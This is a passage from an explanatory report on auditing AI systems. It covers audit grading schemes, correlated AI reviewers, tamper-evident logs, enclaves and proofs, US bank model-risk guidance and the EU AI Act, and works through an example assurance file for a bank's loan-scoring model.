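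Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions that AVERI, a new institute that promotes such audits, plans further pilots.

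Stating a level would also be useful for ordinary systems. In the EU's platform audits, for example, it would show readers how much a positive conclusion relies on the company's own description. An auditor who relied mainly on the company's statements could claim only level 1.

### Grading by the weakest element

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade the audit itself. They give it three scores from 0 to 3, and the lowest becomes the overall grade:

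- *Control of the auditor.* An agent that reviews itself scores 0. An auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays, with enforceable access, scores 3.
- *Shared technology.* An auditor who relies on the same AI model and tools as the auditee scores 0, because both are likely to miss the same things.
- *Evidence.* The system's own account of its actions scores 0. Records that nobody could have altered or invented undetected score 3.

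A simple formula explains the second score. Suppose the auditee's AI and the auditor's AI each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. Then

chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each AI misses 10 percent of faults (p = 0.10) and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.44, this rises to about 5 percent, and if ρ is 1, the second AI adds nothing. Adding AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because n equally correlated reviewers are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. The judges were scoring text, so the figure may differ for audits.

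The protocol has not been tried on a real audit, but Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated its effects for a hypothetical AI agent that checks purchases. In one set-up, an internal team audits the agent using a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The team would find and report 5.9 percent of the faults the logs could reveal and none of those that require tamper-evident records to detect. These results depend on assumed probabilities, and other plausible assumptions would put the first figure between 2.0 and 15.7 percent.

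The protocol's own calculations also show a weakness in its overall grade. An internal team with different technology and excellent records gets a grade of 1, but in the worst case it catches 51.6 percent of faults. An outside firm with middling scores on all three measures gets a 2 and catches 45.8 percent. Readers therefore need all three scores, which the protocol requires auditors to publish.

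Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the protocol for agents that act with little supervision. They consider a conventional model audit sufficient for a classifier that scores applications but leaves the decision to a person. Their questions about who controls the auditor and who could have altered the records are still worth asking about such a classifier.

### Requirements for robustness

A system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs or circumstances change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) derives 43 requirements for auditing robustness from 74 studies. When 128 practitioners rated the requirements, about 81 percent of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners found the requirements relevant and practical, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more faults.

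These proposals start from the requirement that a robustness claim must name the system, the change and the acceptable result. An auditor can test the claim that "the loan model's AUC stays above 0.75 when one applicant in 20 leaves the income field empty", but not the claim that "the loan model is robust". The testable claim does not commit the bank to anything about how the model performs in a recession.

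Practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, covering outside suppliers. The auditor should list the external models, data and services that the system depends on, and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion. Under this requirement, the Dutch passport office, which did not know what its supplier's software measured, would have had to admit that the conclusion was seriously restricted.

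### Technical means of securing evidence

Some of these proposals use cryptography to show that records are genuine.

**Fingerprints.** A test is of little value if the bank makes its decisions with a different version of the model. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, ties the two together. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that matches. The procedure is as follows:

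1. The bank puts everything that determines a decision into one package, including the weights, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs.
2. The auditor calculates the package's fingerprint, tests the package and records the fingerprint in the test report.
3. The bank's lending software calculates the fingerprint of the package it loads and stores it with every decision.
4. The auditor compares the stored fingerprints with the one in the report.

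If the bank retrains the model in September, the fingerprint changes, and the auditor can see which decisions the test covers. The fingerprint does not show how much the model's behaviour has changed, because correcting a spelling mistake in the code alters the fingerprint as completely as new weights do. The method costs almost nothing. Its main limitation is that the third step relies on the bank's own software, which could report the old fingerprint while running a new model.

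The auditor cannot fingerprint a model that a supplier keeps on its own servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures instead, which identify a model by its behaviour. For a scoring model, the auditor could submit the same 1,000 invented applicants every month and check that their scores have not changed.

**Tamper-evident logs.** An administrator can usually edit an ordinary log. To prevent unnoticed edits, the software calculates a fingerprint for each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one is left. This last fingerprint, called the root, depends on every record. Each evening the bank sends the root to an outsider, such as the auditor. If someone later changes a refusal from March into an approval, the recalculated root will not match the outsider's copy.

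The auditor can check one decision in a log of a million with only that record, the root and 20 other fingerprints, because 2^20 is about a million. But a false or incomplete record entered before the evening also gets a valid fingerprint. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. They therefore want each record to state whether the observation was complete, what population it came from and what was left out. An auditor at the bank could also compare the number of logged decisions with the number of applications received.

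**Secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, which is designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what is inside. This allows a test in which neither side reveals its secrets:

1. The bank and the auditor agree on a test program and record its fingerprint.
2. The enclave loads the program, the bank's encrypted model and the auditor's encrypted test cases.
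3. The processor calculates the fingerprint of the program it loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the agreed one.
5. The program releases only the test results, signed with a key that exists only inside the enclave.

When the test runs in an enclave, the bank never sees the test cases, so it cannot prepare for them, and the auditor never sees the model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for evaluating AI, according to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The enclave's signature proves which program ran, but it doesn't prove that the program tested the right thing. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers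 have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

**Proofs of a result.** The fourth method lets the auditor check a score without having to trust the hardware. The bank first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a fingerprint. When it scores an applicant, it also converts the calculation into equations that hold only if every step was correct, and produces a short proof that they hold. The auditor's software checks the proof against the commitment, the applicant's data and the score. In the zero-knowledge version, the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

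Such a proof would expose a developer who answered the auditor's query with the result for a different case, as in the experiment on false answers. But producing a proof takes far more computing than calculating a score, and Ghanem and Al-Bander do not consider the method ready for the largest models. The method is feasible for a loan model with four weights, though an auditor who is allowed to see the weights can recalculate the score instead. The proof also does not show whether the applicant's stated income is true.

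All four methods protect the evidence from tampering but don't make it more relevant. If the developer of the hospital risk score had used them all, an auditor could have been certain that the approved model had produced each score, but Black patients would still have missed out on care.

### Bank model validation in the United States

American banks already produce some of this evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It divides the validation of a model into three parts:

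- *Conceptual soundness.* Reviewers examine the design, assumptions and choice of data.
- *Outcomes analysis.* They compare the model's outputs with what later happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* They check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

The regulators also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code. They say model development usually starts with a clear statement of purpose, and an auditor can judge the target variable against that statement.

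The guidance has considerable gaps as a basis for assurance. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers machine-learning models such as credit scores but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It defines model risk in terms of financial consequences, so a bank could validate a model thoroughly without checking whether it works equally well for different groups.

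*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announces the same guidance and withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The regulators also planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

The bank does the validation itself or hires someone to do it. Under the guidance, reviewers should have enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes, but an outside auditor should still treat their work as evidence from the auditee and repeat some of it.

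### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will impose binding duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the main duties that produce evidence. Providers must manage risks (Article 9), govern their data (Article 10), write technical documentation (Article 11), make the system log events (Article 12) and keep the documentation (Article 18). They must also inform users (Article 13), enable human oversight (Article 14) and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Organisations that use a system must monitor it (Article 26).

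These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems that assess credit now have until 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 requires logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident, so a provider could comply with a log that its own administrators can rewrite. The Act also lets some providers assess their own compliance, including credit scoring providers in the original text, while others need an outside body. An independent auditor may therefore never look at the required documents.

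According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change makes testing easier.

### A file for a loan-scoring model

Suppose the bank uses its model to refuse every applicant with a score above 0.30, unless a loan officer overrides the result. It wants to avoid bad loans and to treat people with the same risk alike. An assurance file for the model could have nine parts:

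| Item | Claim it supports | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identity | The bank made these decisions with the model that the auditor tested | The bank's software, with a fingerprint the auditor recalculates |
| Data origin | The training loans represent the bank's lending, apart from stated gaps | The bank or its supplier; the auditor compares the totals with the ledger |
| Reason for the target variable | Missed payments are a sensible stand-in for what the bank cares about | The managers responsible for lending |
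| Auditor's tests | Predicted risks match what happened | The auditor |
| Subgroup results with uncertainty | Equal scores mean equal risk in every group, within a stated margin | The auditor, from the bank's data |
| Change log | Nobody changed the model unnoticed, and the bank knows whom each change affected | The bank; an outsider holds the daily roots |
| Live monitoring | Current applicants and repayments still resemble those in the tests | The bank, within limits agreed with the auditor |
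| Override records | Staff depart from the model for good reasons | Loan officers, through the lending software |
| Events that end validity | The conclusion still applies | The auditor writes the list; the bank reports the events |

The figures in the rest of this example are invented. The bank trained the model on 50,000 loans, of which 5,000, or 10 percent, went bad. The auditor finds 52,400 loans in the ledger for the same period. The bank sold the other 2,400 to a debt collector, and 1,800 of them had gone bad. Including them raises the share of bad loans to 13 percent, so the model has learned from records that make borrowers look safer than they are. The developers' description of the data might never have mentioned the sale. The file also has to state that the data contain no outcomes for refused applicants.

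The managers should explain why they chose three missed payments within two years as the target variable, what else they considered and whom the choice could harm. A sentence of approval is not enough. Some customers avoid missing a payment only by borrowing elsewhere. If the managers care about this, the developers could use credit records to train a second model that predicts such borrowing, and the auditor could compare whom the two models refuse.

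For the main test, once the bank has corrected and retrained the model, the auditor takes 2,000 later loans that the model approved with scores averaging 0.25. About 500 should have gone bad, and exactly 500 did. The auditor then divides the same loans into two groups, each with an average score of 0.25:

- Group A: 416 of 1,600 loans went bad, or 26 percent.
- Group B: 84 of 400 loans went bad, or 21 percent.

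The model was accurate overall but overestimated the risk of group B, so the bank has probably refused some people from group B who were as safe as people it accepted from group A. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,600 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 400) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.045

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points. With only 100 loans from group B, the interval would run from about −3 to 13 points, and the file would have to state that the test could not show which group the model favoured.

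The change log should record the effect of each change as well as the date and the person who approved it. After retraining the model, the bank can score the last 10,000 applications with both versions. If the new version refuses 600 applicants whom the old one accepted, and accepts 250 whom the old one refused, the auditor can examine who those 850 applicants are.

Because the target variable covers two years, the newest complete monitoring results always describe loans at least two years old. In the meantime, the bank can track measures that are available sooner, such as the applicants' average debt, the share of scores above 0.30 and payments missed in the first three months. These show when something has changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate.

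Override records can also provide some of the missing evidence on refused applicants, for example if loan officers approved 300 people whom the model had refused. The officers presumably chose the most promising cases, so the results will look better than they would for a random sample of refused applicants. The records should also show how often officers agreed with the model and how long they took over each decision, to help auditors check whether they were approving its results without thinking.

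The last item is a list of events that would end an audit conclusion, since these conclusions soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions fails. For the loan model, the list could include a new fingerprint, a different threshold, a new type of loan, a monitoring figure outside its limits, a change of data supplier, or the passing of 12 months. Without the list, the bank could keep showing regulators a favourable report long after retraining the model.

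### Cost and confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues' estimates are for companies that build the largest AI systems, and a $300,000 audit would make no sense for a small lender with a simple model. Amsterdam paid Deloitte only €35,000 to examine its welfare model. Much of the loan file consists of records a careful bank needs anyway. A supplier could also produce the parts on data origin and version identity once for all its customers, leaving each lender to test the model on its own borrowers.

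This answer is less convincing for organisations with poor records. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and reconstructing it is expensive for an organisation that has kept none. Evidence about outcomes can also be slow or expensive to obtain, because the bank may have to wait two years or make some loans it expects to lose money on.

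Certification is another way to reassure customers, but it can be slow and expensive. In an international scheme for certifying secure computer products, described in DSIT's roadmap, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. DSIT also warns that certifying methods of AI assurance too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the methods harder to update.

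Companies also worry about confidentiality. DSIT found that they may withhold information for commercial reasons, and that some fear revealing too much when they have no clear list of what auditors need. A file with fixed contents helps with that fear, and enclaves can protect the weights and test cases, but neither replaces conversations with staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo said that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given nothing, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

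Lam and colleagues accept that companies can withhold some details, but want them to publish at least the result for each condition. The bank could publish its subgroup results and the list of events that end validity without revealing its weights. Anthropic's chief executive has promised outside evaluators that the company will not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, expects decisions about redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An auditor should therefore settle the rules on redaction before starting work.

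### Scarce skills

In 2025 the UK's AI assurance sector had about 524 companies and 12,500 workers, but DSIT reported that the companies struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and auditing. They mostly trained auditors themselves because few useful courses existed. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. That may be right for a company building frontier models, but two or three people could audit the bank's four-weight model.

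DSIT considered the market too young for accrediting whole firms, so it decided to begin with the profession. A group of organisations would develop a skills framework and later a scheme for certifying or registering individuals. DSIT also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods (OECD, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026).

Auditors could use AI to make up for the shortage of people, but the evidence so far suggests caution. METR's investigators found that their own AI agents were often unreliable, and an agent built on the auditee's model may share its blind spots. An FRC review cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

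The UK government's September 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks in public bodies shows why expertise is still necessary. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it treats independent testing and logging as ways to reduce risk but does not specify how independent the testers must be or whether anyone could alter the logs. A team without audit experience could record both measures and lower its risk score on weak evidence.

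### No agreed pass mark

The bank cannot determine from any of the proposals how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Technical standards for AI are still developing, and DSIT cites research suggesting that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves lead to harm. Lam and colleagues want a clear pass or fail, but their conditions for New York require a company to calculate its impact ratios properly and do not set a minimum for those ratios.

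The best available reply is to agree on a pass mark for each system before anyone sees the results, as Meta and the Justice Department did. The bank, its auditor and ideally a regulator could decide, for example, that borrowers with equal scores may differ in actual risk by no more than 3 percentage points. Owotogbe and colleagues' approach to robustness claims supports this, because a claim without an acceptance criterion cannot fail. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should also be able to set their own criteria, not just confirm the company's.

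A numerical limit still leaves open who has the burden of proof. In the loan example, the estimated gap was 5 points, above the limit of 3, but the interval from 0.5 to 9.5 includes values on both sides of the limit. The model therefore fails if the bank has to show that the gap is below 3 points, but passes if the auditor has to show that it is above 3. Under the second rule, a bank with little data on group B would pass even more easily. Putting the burden on the bank gives it a reason to collect better data, but a small lender with a fair model might be unable to prove that it is fair.
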